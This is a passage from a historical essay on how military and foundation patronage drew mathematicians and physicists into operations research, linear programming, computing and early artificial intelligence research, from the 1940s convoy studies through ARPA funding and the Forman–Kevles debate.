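But geometry alone cannot explain the American figures. The largest convoys had almost the same number of escorts as the smallest, so each escort had a longer stretch to guard, yet losses per convoy did not rise. One reason, according to the Navy study, is that a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards could cross only three or four columns of ships, so further columns did not give it more targets. Large convoys also made ships harder to find. The study estimated that U-boats would make about one-sixteenth as many contacts with 64 ships sailing together as with the same ships sailing separately, even allowing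 for the greater distance at which they could see a convoy's smoke.

The result also depended on German tactics. U-boat commanders usually tried to slip past the escorts and pick off individual ships at close range. Royal Navy analysts worried that groups of U-boats might instead stay outside the escorts and fire long-range torpedoes into the mass of ships, which would make a large, dense convoy a better target. In *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) tested those wartime studies with a computer simulation and concluded that the fear was justified. The Germans never adopted the tactic, partly because they had no comparable research.

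Convoys also affected how much cargo ships delivered. In June 1943, American coastal ships in convoy carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried by sailing independently, because they waited in port for convoys to form and then travelled at the speed of the slowest ship. The Navy study assumed monthly losses at sea of 4% for ships in convoy and 20% for independent ships. On those figures, convoys would deliver more cargo only if the war lasted more than about seven months. The National Research Council thought operations research often contributed most by finding a better measure of success, and counting cargo delivered as well as ships saved is a good example.

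### Weaver's Applied Mathematics Panel

American mathematicians wanted to help with wartime research but had difficulty getting in. The engineers, chemists and physicists who organised wartime science at first set up no section for mathematics. Leading mathematicians formed committees to offer their services, partly because they expected postwar funding to depend on how useful each science had been. The organisers doubted that mathematicians could be practical, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, dismissed one committee as "too 'pure'".

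At the end of 1942 the government finally created an Applied Mathematics Panel and put Warren Weaver in charge, without first consulting the American Mathematical Society. Weaver, still the Rockefeller Foundation's director for natural sciences, had already led wartime research on aiming guns. He could work with both engineers and mathematicians but found some of the mathematicians hard to manage. He had trouble with John von Neumann, tried hard to find a use for Norbert Wiener's talents, and eventually terminated the statistician Jerzy Neyman's contract.

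One of the panel's greatest successes was a programme to train mathematicians for operations research groups. It also gave mathematicians a reason to take applied problems seriously. Before the war, few American academics worked on such problems, and many pure mathematicians believed that people turned to applications only when they found pure mathematics too hard. Even in 1945, nobody could tell whether the change would outlast the war.

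### Why most of them went home

Most recruits to operations research had joined to serve in the war, and their reason for doing it ended with the war. Blackett's interest waned, although he kept speaking and writing about his wartime work. He returned to physics and won a Nobel Prize in 1948 for research on cosmic rays and the atomic nucleus. William Shockley, who had been Morse's deputy for a time, went back to Bell Laboratories and helped invent the transistor.

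In 1945, operations research had little to offer its wartime scientists. It had no university departments and no journal, and much of their work was still secret. Physicists who returned to their old subject after four years were also probably less far behind than if they had left in peacetime, because the war had interrupted their colleagues' research too. We can therefore learn little from wartime recruitment about how to persuade scientists to change field permanently.

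Military leaders worried about losing the scientists after the war. In his annual report for 1945, James Forrestal, the secretary of the Navy, wrote that scientists had an obligation to the nation to continue military research in peacetime, and asked how to set up channels for them to do so. Vannevar Bush proposed a civilian foundation to pay for basic research, but Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950. In the meantime, the armed forces funded research themselves.

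Morse, one of the physicists who stayed involved, was teaching two courses in operations research at MIT by 1948. He also started two-week summer sessions there for civil servants and people from industry. The National Research Council paid for doctoral scholarships and conferences. Johns Hopkins University began a programme in 1952 and offered a doctorate two years later. By then a student could plan a career in the subject, which had hardly been possible when Blackett and Morse recruited their groups.

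### The Navy looks for mathematicians

The Navy established the Office of Naval Research in 1946, and for its first four years the office was the main government sponsor of research in the United States. Mina Rees, who had been Weaver's wartime assistant, headed its mathematics programme. She doubted at first that mathematicians would let the military pay for their peacetime work. She also feared that funding for applied work would divide them, so she discussed her plans with most of the country's leading mathematicians and mathematics departments.

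In January 1948 Rees announced that the office was committed primarily to fundamental research, though she thought the Navy would naturally find applied work easiest to justify. About four-fifths of the money went to applied mathematics, statistics, numerical analysis and computing machines, but more than a third of the contracts had theoretical aims. A theorist and a few students cost much less than a computer, so the Navy could support a good deal of pure mathematics for little money.

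The problem that drew in Albert Tucker's group came from the Air Force. During the war the mathematician George Dantzig had taught its staff to draw up "programs", schedules that matched training, maintenance, supply and combat to the available equipment. Each took about seven months to prepare, which left no time to look for a better one. When the Air Force asked Dantzig to mechanise the process in 1946, planners still had no explicit goal and chose between schedules using rules issued by their superiors.

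*Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1981) illustrates the difficulty of planning with the problem of assigning 70 people to 70 jobs. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, far too many for any computer to compare one by one. In mid-1947 Dantzig restated the planning problem as one of linear programming, which means minimising a linear quantity, such as total cost, subject to linear equations and inequalities. That summer he proposed the simplex method for solving such problems. It moves step by step from one corner of the set of permitted solutions to another, and stops when no neighbouring corner is better.

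On 3 October 1947 Dantzig visited von Neumann in Princeton to ask for advice. He began by carefully explaining the Air Force's needs, until von Neumann told him to get to the point. Dantzig then put the mathematics on the blackboard in under a minute. "Oh that!" von Neumann said, and lectured him on the theory of the problem for an hour and a half. Von Neumann had recently finished a book on game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and suspected that Dantzig's planning problem was mathematically the same as one kind of game.

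Dantzig met Tucker on another visit to Princeton, in June 1948. Tucker studied topology, the properties that shapes keep when stretched or bent. He drove Dantzig to the railway station, and on the way Dantzig briefly explained linear programming. Tucker remarked that it might be connected with the laws of electrical networks. A few days later the Office of Naval Research asked Tucker to lead a project on linear programming.

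Tucker hired two graduate students for the summer, David Gale and Harold Kuhn. Kuhn was finishing a doctorate on group theory and had asked for a job because he needed the money. The three of them read von Neumann and Morgenstern's book and a note von Neumann had written after Dantzig's visit, and set out to determine exactly how games and linear programmes were related.

### A game and its linear programme

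In a two-player game, Row and Column each choose one of two options without knowing the other's choice. Column then pays Row the amount shown.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 4 | 1 |
| Row plays Bottom | 2 | 3 |

Row receives at least 2 by always playing Bottom, and Column pays at most 3 by always playing Right. Both can improve on these guarantees by choosing at random with suitable probabilities.

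Let Row play Top with probability p₁ and Bottom with probability p₂. Row wants the largest average payment v that is guaranteed whatever Column does:

- Maximise v
- subject to 4p₁ + 2p₂ ≥ v (if Column plays Left)
- and p₁ + 3p₂ ≥ v (if Column plays Right)
- with p₁ + p₂ = 1 and neither probability negative.

This is a linear programme. Its solution is p₁ = 1/4 and p₂ = 3/4, which gives Row an average of 2.5 against either choice.

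Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual, which has one variable for each limit in the original. Here the two limits correspond to Left and Right, so the dual's variables are the probabilities q₁ and q₂ with which Column plays them. Column wants the smallest average payment w that Row cannot exceed:

- Minimise w
- subject to 4q₁ + q₂ ≤ w (if Row plays Top)
- and 2q₁ + 3q₂ ≤ w (if Row plays Bottom)
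- with q₁ + q₂ = 1 and neither probability negative.

The solution is q₁ = q₂ = 1/2, and w is also 2.5.

Row's plan guarantees Row an average payment of at least v, and Column's plan limits that average to at most w. When the players use these plans against each other, the average must lie between v and w, so v can never be greater than w. If v and w are equal, each player's plan is the best available.

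Proving that the two numbers always meet is much harder. Von Neumann had done so for games of this kind in 1928, with his minimax theorem. The duality theorem extends the result to linear programmes in general. If the original programme has a best value, so does its dual, and the two values are equal. In a planning problem, the dual's variables act as prices, giving the value of slightly more of each scarce item, such as aircraft or trained crews.

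Tucker, Kuhn and Gale presented a proof of the duality theorem in Chicago in June 1949, at the first conference on linear programming. Dantzig had written a proof for his colleagues at the Pentagon in January 1948, but did not publish it because he regarded the result as von Neumann's. Duality turned a problem about military supplies into a theorem that appealed to pure mathematicians because it was symmetrical and could obviously be extended. Trying to extend it kept Kuhn and Tucker in the field after the summer job ended.

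They could make this change without giving up much. Both remained mathematicians in university departments, and the Navy mainly paid for summer salaries, visitors, conferences and travel. Kuhn later told Kjeldsen that the military had not directly influenced his work, and that he was free to choose it for its theoretical interest and to publish it. The Navy continued to support Tucker's project until 1972.

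The project also reached people who had never intended to work on planning. Werner Fenchel, a Danish expert on convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, was visiting Princeton in 1951 when Tucker invited him to lecture. To study inequalities, Fenchel had already devised a way of pairing one convex function with another. Once he learned about the new subject, he used this method to derive the first duality theorem for nonlinear problems.

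### Why Karush's theorem went unnoticed

When Dantzig presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians, the economist Harold Hotelling objected that "we all know the world is non-linear". Von Neumann answered for Dantzig that people should use the method only where its assumptions held. Kuhn and Tucker took on the nonlinear case, though according to Kjeldsen they did so to generalise duality, not because anyone needed an answer.

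In the summer of 1950 they presented a theorem about minimising a quantity f(x) when other quantities g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on must not exceed zero. If x is the best permitted point, and the limits satisfy a technical condition there, then there are numbers u₁, u₂ and so on, none of them negative, such that

∇f(x) + u₁∇g₁(x) + u₂∇g₂(x) + … = 0, and uᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope of a function in each direction. Under the first equation, the pull towards a lower f must exactly balance the push of the limits. Under the second, any limit not in force at x must have a multiplier u of zero.

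For example, suppose we want to minimise (x − 3)² when x must not exceed 2. The best permitted value is x = 2, where the slope of (x − 3)² is −2. The constraint function g(x) = x − 2 has a slope of 1, so the equation balances when u = 2. Raising the limit slightly would lower the minimum at a rate of 2 per unit. If the limit were 5, it would have no effect, so x = 3 would be best and u would be zero.

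The theorem quickly became famous and started a new field, nonlinear programming. But William Karush had proved essentially the same result in his master's thesis at the University of Chicago in December 1939. Nobody encouraged him to publish it. Fritz John proved a closely related theorem, but the *Duke Mathematical Journal* rejected his paper, and it attracted no attention when it appeared elsewhere in 1948.

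In *A Contextualized Historical Analysis of the Kuhn–Tucker Theorem in Nonlinear Programming*, Kjeldsen (2000) attributes the different receptions to what each result meant to the people around its author. Chicago's mathematicians specialised in the calculus of variations, which is used to find the best curve or path rather than the best set of numbers. Of the 35 doctorates that the head of the department, Gilbert Bliss, supervised between 1927 and 1937, 34 were in that subject. This group saw Karush's theorem as a simple version of the problems they cared about, useful mainly for tidying up. John was interested in the geometry of convex bodies.

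When Kuhn and Tucker's theorem appeared, several groups already had a use for it. The first conference on linear programming had taken place the year before, the Navy was paying for research on the subject, and operations researchers were looking for mathematical tools to teach. None of this existed in 1939, when Karush proved his theorem. Kuhn and Tucker's theorem was no cleverer than Karush's, but by then the Navy had helped to create an audience that would recognise its importance.

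Karush did little to claim credit. He met Tucker at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research organisation, but never mentioned the thesis. Kuhn learned about it from a 1974 textbook and wrote to tell Karush that he had "clear priority". Karush replied that he had felt "rather diffident" about such early work. Many textbooks now call the result the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker theorem.

Kjeldsen's comparison shows that the same mathematics can have very different effects in different settings, but it cannot separate the effect of the Navy's money from the effects of everything else that had changed since 1939. Dantzig lists four things that came together between 1947 and 1949: the promise of electronic computers, mathematicians' wartime experience of real problems, interest in mechanising planning, and money for applied research. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had also proposed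 a form of linear programming in 1939, for planning production, but his government neglected it, so having a practical application was evidently not enough either.

### Did mathematics take over the field?

The Navy's logistics programme also helped to bring operations research into business schools. Fred Rigby, who ran the programme, later said that he and its researchers had "set the dominant pattern" in which management science developed. The Navy had this much influence even though, after choosing which subject to support, it let mathematicians such as Kuhn work on the questions within it that interested them.

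Some practitioners disliked the result almost immediately. In 1953 Norman Hitchman warned in the journal of the new American society for operations research that it was making the field seem almost synonymous with mathematics and physics. W. N. Jessop complained in 1956 that linear programming was "so delightful to the pure mathematician" that many papers were not based on any real situation. Morse, by contrast, argued in 1955 that the field needed its own mathematics, and that people working to short deadlines could not develop it. He thought no science could keep growing unless its theory grew too.

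The critics' best example was game theory. Economists at first showed little interest in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, but RAND made the subject a major part of its mathematical research, and courses in operations research taught it. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff and Leonard Arnoff concluded in their 1957 textbook that "very little has been accomplished by way of applying the theory". Two decades later, George Lindsey told an international conference much the same. The best-developed parts of the theory did not cover the many real conflicts that have more than two sides or allow both sides to gain.

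The historian Philip Mirowski goes further and argues that military money distorted game theory. In his view, it encouraged mathematicians to concentrate on contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a simple picture of the Cold War, and delayed work on other kinds of solution. Kjeldsen doubts that the damage was great. John Nash published his more general idea of equilibrium in 1950, early in the subject's history, and consulted for RAND in the same period. Economists later made his idea central to the theory.

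Ackoff returned to the larger complaint in 1979, in *The Future of Operational Research Is Past*. He had helped found the academic field in America and co-written the 1957 textbook, and he now declared American operations research dead, though not yet buried. He argued that universities had filled their courses with teachers who had never practised the subject and who taught students to apply mathematical techniques to textbook problems. But managers faced what he called "messes", tangles of changing problems that affected one another, and the best solution to a model did not help them much if the model left out what mattered. As a result, he thought, executives had stopped consulting operations researchers about important decisions and given them minor technical problems instead.

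This criticism is that the field's agenda was distorted, and the recruits' habits were at least as much to blame as the patron's demands. Blackett's biologists and physicists had started with the records of an operation and used whatever mathematics it required. Mathematicians trained on duality had good reason to start with a theorem, because their departments rewarded theorems. They also had less access to the people who made decisions. The National Research Council had warned in 1951 that operations research would no longer be operations research if it were "tucked away in some obscure corner of the organization chart", and a university department was even further from the decision-makers.

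Michael Pidd, a British operational researcher, and others have replied that the field survived and changed. Practitioners kept finding work in companies and governments, and some, especially in Britain, developed methods to help a group agree on what its problem is before anyone builds a model. These methods address part of Ackoff's complaint. But survival alone does not refute him, since a university subject can keep its students, journals and posts while losing touch with the people it was meant to help.

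A stronger reply is that the mathematics was useful in practice. Dantzig recalled that commercial uses of linear programming began in 1951 and soon multiplied. Many industries still use the simplex method. Nonlinear programming also proved useful, although Kuhn and Tucker had no application in mind.

It can take years to find out whether a piece of theory is a distraction. In the late 1970s Leonid Khachiyan proved that an algorithm could solve every linear programme in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, which nobody had proved of the simplex method. Dantzig wrote in 1981 that the new algorithm was important in theory but "hopelessly slow" in practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published another algorithm with the same kind of guarantee, which led to methods fast enough to compete with Dantzig's simplex method on large practical problems.

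## Computing: machines, a few centres and one dominant patron

The Navy drew Kuhn and Tucker into linear programming with a summer salary and a good theorem, whereas people who joined early computing could get access to machines that few mathematics departments could afford. When the first American electronic computer started running in 1945, no university had a computer science department or degree, so the people who built and programmed such machines had trained in other fields, usually mathematics, physics or engineering. Military and atomic agencies paid for most of the early machines. In 1955 a private foundation made a small grant that helped start artificial intelligence, and from 1962 a single Pentagon office became the main patron of the whole field.

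The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces federal money for computing from 1945 to the 1990s. It uses selected examples, mostly technologies that eventually succeeded, so it is a better guide to what the patrons did than to how often such spending fails.

### Machines as recruiters

Physicists took up electronic computers because they had calculations they could not do any other way. The designers of the first atomic bombs had used desk calculators and punched-card equipment. The Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic computer, but it was first used for a hydrogen bomb calculation. The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories later built and bought their own computers, and some of their staff moved into the computer industry. Cuthbert Hurd, for example, left the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1949 for IBM, where he headed the Applied Science Department.

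John von Neumann built a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with money from the Office of Naval Research and other agencies. It was influential mainly because other institutions copied it. Los Alamos and the RAND Corporation built machines to his design, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for similar ones at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Each new machine needed people who could program it.

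The Institute for Numerical Analysis came closest to a deliberate attempt to recruit mathematicians. The National Bureau of Standards opened it at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1947, with the Navy's support. Numerical analysis is the study of how to find good approximate answers by arithmetic. The institute's mathematicians could work on it alongside the SWAC, a new computer that the bureau built for the Navy. In 1952, Magnus Hestenes, who had trained in the calculus of variations, and Eduard Stiefel, a Swiss topologist, published the conjugate gradient method, which is still a standard way to solve very large systems of linear equations. George Forsythe, another of the institute's mathematicians, later founded Stanford's computer science department.

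The institute closed in 1954 for reasons unrelated to computing. The bureau had been caught up in a controversy over a battery additive and in wider disputes about science policy, and the government had drastically cut its research funds. With the closure, the bureau lost its chance to become the government's centre for computing.

The Whirlwind project at MIT nearly ended too, because of its cost. It began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. Jay Forrester, who led the work, decided by early 1946 to build a general-purpose digital computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. His cost estimate rose from $875,000 to $1.9 million in 1946 and almost $3 million in 1947. By 1949 Whirlwind took up nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget, which also paid for Tucker's linear programming project. The office planned to cut Whirlwind's funding from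 $1.15 million a year to $250,000.

George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, rescued the project. He saw that Whirlwind could help to track Soviet bombers, and he persuaded the Air Force to pay. The Navy spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million. SAGE, the air-defence system that grew out of Whirlwind, cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. It was out of date by the time the Air Force finished installing it in 1963, because missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat.

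SAGE did much better as a training scheme. Many graduate students and young engineers first used a computer on Whirlwind or SAGE, and Kenneth Olsen, who worked on Whirlwind, later founded the Digital Equipment Corporation. RAND set up a separate nonprofit company, the System Development Corporation, to write SAGE's software. One participant recalled that the company saw itself partly as "a university for programmers", so it did not try to match the higher salaries that other employers offered its staff. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 had left for other businesses.

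Most of those people became programmers, though, and access to a computer did not necessarily make a scientist change fields. The National Science Foundation spent $66 million on university computing centres up to 1970, mainly so that physicists, chemists and others could use computers in their own research. They could do so without leaving their fields, like the biologists who used Rochester's cyclotron.

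### The Dartmouth grant

The Rockefeller Foundation had supported computing since the 1930s, when it paid for a mechanical computer Vannevar Bush was building at MIT. In 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, asked Warren Weaver at the foundation for money for a summer seminar on machine intelligence. McCarthy believed enough people were now interested that a concentrated effort would bring rapid progress. His main ally was Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, who had written a book with Weaver. The National Research Council believes the foundation would have given McCarthy much less attention without Shannon.

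Weaver had reservations and left the decision to Robert Morison, the foundation's director for biological and medical research, who was also sceptical and pressed for a wider range of participants. McCarthy and Shannon then brought in Marvin Minsky, another young mathematician, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed a computer for IBM. Their proposal was based on the conjecture that scientists could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

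They asked for $13,500 for two months. Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, roughly what one of Weaver's project grants paid per year in the 1930s. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison wrote to McCarthy in November 1955 that mathematical models of thought were "still difficult to grasp very clearly". He thought they justified "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach", but his colleagues hesitated to risk any substantial sum. The money mainly covered academics' salaries and expenses, while IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND supported their own researchers.

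The workshop, held in the summer of 1956, did not produce the collective advance that McCarthy had hoped for. He later recalled that the participants had come with their own research agendas and mostly kept to them. The most impressive work presented was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia*. Allen Newell, a mathematician, and Herbert Simon, who had trained in political science and economics, had developed it with the programmer Clifford Shaw. Almost all of their funding came from the Air Force, through RAND.

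The Rockefeller grant did pay for a meeting, and the proposal for it gave the field its name. McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast". He had collected papers for an earlier volume under a more modest title, and too few of them dealt with making machines behave intelligently. McCarthy named his field to get funding for it, unlike Weaver's division, which had named molecular biology by grouping together projects it already funded.

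People from the workshop led the field for decades. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* reports that nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international conference in 1977. Six of the conference's nine invited papers were by Simon, Minsky, McCarthy or researchers who had trained under Simon or one of his students. But Simon, Minsky and McCarthy were working on machine intelligence before the foundation paid for anything, so it would be hard to argue that its $7,500 recruited them.

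The field gained its next patron almost by accident in 1957, when McCarthy and Minsky, both then assistant professors of mathematics at MIT, asked the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory for help with an artificial intelligence project. McCarthy recalled that they got "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". In return, they agreed to supervise some of the six mathematics graduate students the laboratory had already committed to supporting. Companies were less patient. IBM had welcomed McCarthy after the workshop, but an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for artificial intelligence.

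### Licklider's office

The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 1962 it set up an Information Processing Techniques Office and hired J. C. R. Licklider to run it. Licklider was a psychologist who had taught at MIT and worked on computers for a military contractor. The office's official aim was better command and control of the armed forces, but Licklider wanted to make computers interactive, so that a person could work with one continuously instead of handing in a calculation and waiting for the result. The agency's director, Jack Ruina, was busy with missile defence and largely left him alone.

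The office's budget rose from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. According to the National Research Council, within two years of its creation the office was giving computer science more money than all other federal agencies combined.

It spent this money with very little paperwork. Programme managers judged proposals without outside reviewers and needed approval only from the head of the office and the director of ARPA. Contracts often ran for several years, so a graduate student could rely on support until the end of a doctorate. The money went to teams. Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, could not remember "a single case where we ever funded a single individual's work". He thought that individuals could find support elsewhere, and that universities made it hard to build large systems because they rewarded personal achievement.

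Most of the managers were researchers on leave from universities for about two years. Each head of the office could choose his successor, and Licklider picked Ivan Sutherland, a young specialist in computer graphics whom he had met when Sutherland was a student at MIT. This kept the office's aims steady through the 1960s. The Office of Naval Research also helped ARPA find researchers by giving them small contracts, which ARPA could follow with much larger ones.

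Licklider had as much freedom as Weaver, knew his subject better at the start, and had much closer ties to the people he funded. The office's largest early commitment was Project MAC, which began at MIT in 1963 and received $25 million by 1970. If the office's budget averaged about $15 million a year in that period, the project received roughly a fifth of it. Licklider later returned to MIT and ran Project MAC, then went back to ARPA for a second term. Communications of the ACM says this may look "a little too cozy by modern standards", but calls the agency's early results in computing spectacular.

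Project MAC set out to develop time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have sole use of it. Sharing made economic sense because a mainframe's power rose with roughly the square of its price. Two groups that pooled their money could buy a machine about four times as powerful as each could afford alone. MIT had already built a time-sharing system with a grant from the National Science Foundation, and by 1964 that system served 24 terminals around the campus. The system that Project MAC finished in 1969 eventually supported 1,000 terminals, 300 of them at once.

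Funding for mathematicians interested in machine intelligence grew enormously. About a third of Project MAC's annual budget of $2.3 million, or some $770,000, went to artificial intelligence, and the money came with few specific objectives. This was about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. Newell wrote in 1984 that nothing like ARPA's effort "had been in our wildest imaginings".

ARPA also held annual meetings where its researchers presented and argued over their results, and separate conferences for their graduate students. These gatherings played much the same role in computing as the Cold Spring Harbor summers had in phage research, except that ARPA funded everyone present.

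### Where the money went and whom it trained

ARPA concentrated its support on MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford, where McCarthy had moved in 1963. According to an estimate repeated in *Communications of the ACM*, the agency spent more on artificial intelligence than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. Carnegie Mellon caught up by the 1970s. The National Research Council describes the result as a two-tier system, with those three universities and the Stanford Research Institute at the top and nine other universities, including Columbia and Texas, below them.

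The centres soon produced their own recruits, and the field no longer had to rely on people from mathematics and physics. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon founded computer science departments in 1965, and MIT followed in 1968. The wider discipline grew very fast:

| Computer science | 1965 or 1966 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Departments awarding doctorates (United States and Canada) | 6 | 148 |
| Graduate students (United States) | 257 | 11,500 |
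| Doctorates awarded in the year (United States) | 19 | over 900 |

Between 1985 and 1995, federal money supported about 56% of graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering at three top universities (MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley). In American departments as a whole, the share rose from 14% to 20% over roughly the same period.

ARPA was only partly responsible for this growth. By the mid-1960s a commercial computer industry was hiring graduates as fast as universities could train them, which gave students a reason to choose the subject and universities a reason to teach it. The National Science Foundation paid for new courses and spread its grants across many more universities than ARPA did. The case for ARPA's importance is strongest in artificial intelligence, because IBM had already lost interest and few other patrons would have supported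 large groups for a decade without a product.

The few centres where computing was concentrated trained far more people than they could employ, and ARPA did little to help graduates continue the same work at other universities. The National Research Council suggests that this spread the centres' methods faster, because graduates had to take them elsewhere. The effect seems to have been unintended. Of the new computer science PhDs in 1970 whose jobs are known, 56% went into universities and 36% into industry. By 1995, 37% went into universities and 48% into industry.

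### Approaches the centres did not favour

A patron that relies on a few groups also adopts their research preferences. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, the first four artificial intelligence researchers to win the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had founded the three leading laboratories. All four preferred symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates statements according to explicit rules of logic. The main alternative was the neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early ones, called perceptrons, with money from the Navy.

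Neural network research revived in the 1980s in a group around David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked together at the University of California, San Diego. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so the three best-funded laboratories had chosen what proved to be the less powerful approach. But Rosenblatt's work on neural networks also had a military patron, and the AAU, an association of research universities, lists the Defense Department among the San Diego group's supporters. The leading scientists' preferences therefore probably explain the laboratories' choice better than any military requirement does. Several of these scientists were mathematicians, for whom proving theorems was a natural first test of intelligence. Early networks had far less data and computing power than later ones, so nobody can say how much sooner they would have succeeded with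 ARPA's full support.

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to developing a computer program that could understand continuous speech. Most of the groups he funded tried to give the computer knowledge of grammar, the subject under discussion and what the speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students who had moved to Carnegie Mellon for its computers and expertise, relied on statistics instead.

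Their method combined two probabilities. If A is the recorded sound and W is a possible sequence of words, the program looks for the W that makes

P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how often people say those words in that order. Suppose that a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" better than "recognise speech", by three to two, but people say the second phrase a hundred times as often. The product is then about 67 times larger for "recognise speech", and the program chooses it.

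The Bakers' approach soon did better than its competitors, although one writer described it as far out of step with the mainstream at Carnegie Mellon and as having "nothing but numbers" in it. A related Carnegie Mellon system came closest to meeting ARPA's goals in 1976, and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully agreed in advance how to test the systems, and the agency ended the programme after a dispute over the results. IBM continued such research, and the Bakers worked there before founding a company that sold dictation software for ordinary computers in the 1990s.

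The mathematics of the statistical method came partly from outside artificial intelligence, and the leading laboratories did not expect the method to win. Yet the Bakers developed it inside one of those laboratories on an ARPA project, which suggests that a well-funded centre can have room for dissenters if its patron does not specify which method to use.

Having several patrons was more reliable protection. In the 1970s, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at Berkeley wanted to build a relational database, which stores information in linked tables. According to the National Research Council, ARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned Stonebraker down because the Defense Department was already paying for other database research. The National Science Foundation, an Air Force research office and another part of the Navy funded the work instead, and relational databases became the dominant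 kind.

### Three blows to the funding

Artificial intelligence depended on a few patrons, who expected the impressive results its researchers had promised. Simon predicted in 1960 that, in much less than 25 years, machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation. Between 1966 and 1973, two official reports and an act of Congress challenged such confidence or the funding behind it.

Machine translation suffered first. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency sponsored a scientific panel, ALPAC, to examine progress in the field. ALPAC published a critical report in 1966, and American funding then collapsed. All the main patrons had consulted the same panel, so researchers had no other source of funding.

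During the Vietnam War, many people objected to the military's influence over universities, and in 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a clear relationship to a specific military function. The law was short-lived, and some programme managers thought they would only have to rewrite their project descriptions. But it helped to push defence research towards shorter-term goals. The department's funding for mathematics and computer science fell in 1975 to its lowest level in two decades. Funding for artificial intelligence at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, but ARPA demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. Some basic research moved to the National Science Foundation, which was less inclined to favour a few universities.

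The third setback came from Britain in 1973, when the Science Research Council published a survey of artificial intelligence by James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who had not worked in the field. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but saw no case for an ambitious science of machine intelligence that joined the two.

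The Lighthill report's effect in the United States is uncertain. It prompted the Defense Department to set up its own panel, and ARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. But Saul Amarel, who later ran ARPA's computing office, insisted that the report "didn't affect this country".

Interest in artificial intelligence seems to have grown between 1973 and 1978, although popular histories often treat 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when money and interest collapsed. The main American computing society's special interest group for artificial intelligence grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Joining a group costs much less than running a laboratory, so these figures are evidence of interest, not funding. They suggest that the cuts fell mainly on the few places that had received the big contracts, whose members also wrote most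 of the memoirs.

Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when ARPA announced a programme to spend $1 billion over ten years on advanced computing and artificial intelligence. Total federal funding for artificial intelligence rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, but the share going to applied research also rose, from 58% to 69%. ARPA had also learned from the argument over speech research. When it returned to the subject, it agreed tests with the researchers in advance and compared their systems every year. As a result, good techniques spread quickly, though researchers may have tried fewer different approaches.

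### Forman and Kevles on military money

Computing shared its main patron, the military, with physics, and historians of physics have argued most directly about whether such patronage distorts a science. In a 1987 article on the origins of quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, Paul Forman argued that military money had redirected American physics between 1940 and 1960 towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. Physicists still believed that they were choosing their own problems, but Forman thought this belief hid how far their patrons' needs had come to shape those choices.

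The military's share of the funding makes his argument much stronger. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) cites Forman's finding that the military paid for 98% of academic physics research in 1954, an even larger share than in 1949. The military could also bring a field together. In 1958 the Office of Naval Research asked the physicist Charles Townes to organise a conference on the technological uses of quantum resonances. The organisers called its subject "quantum electronics", which placed it on the border between physics and engineering.

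Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957 and that physicists became deeply involved in national security. But he argues that physics flourished under this arrangement and became more diverse. High-energy particle physics, which had no obvious military use, grew alongside the branches that had one. Physicists also had influence of their own through a science advisory committee, which gave them access to the White House from 1951. They used that access to help speed up the missile programme.

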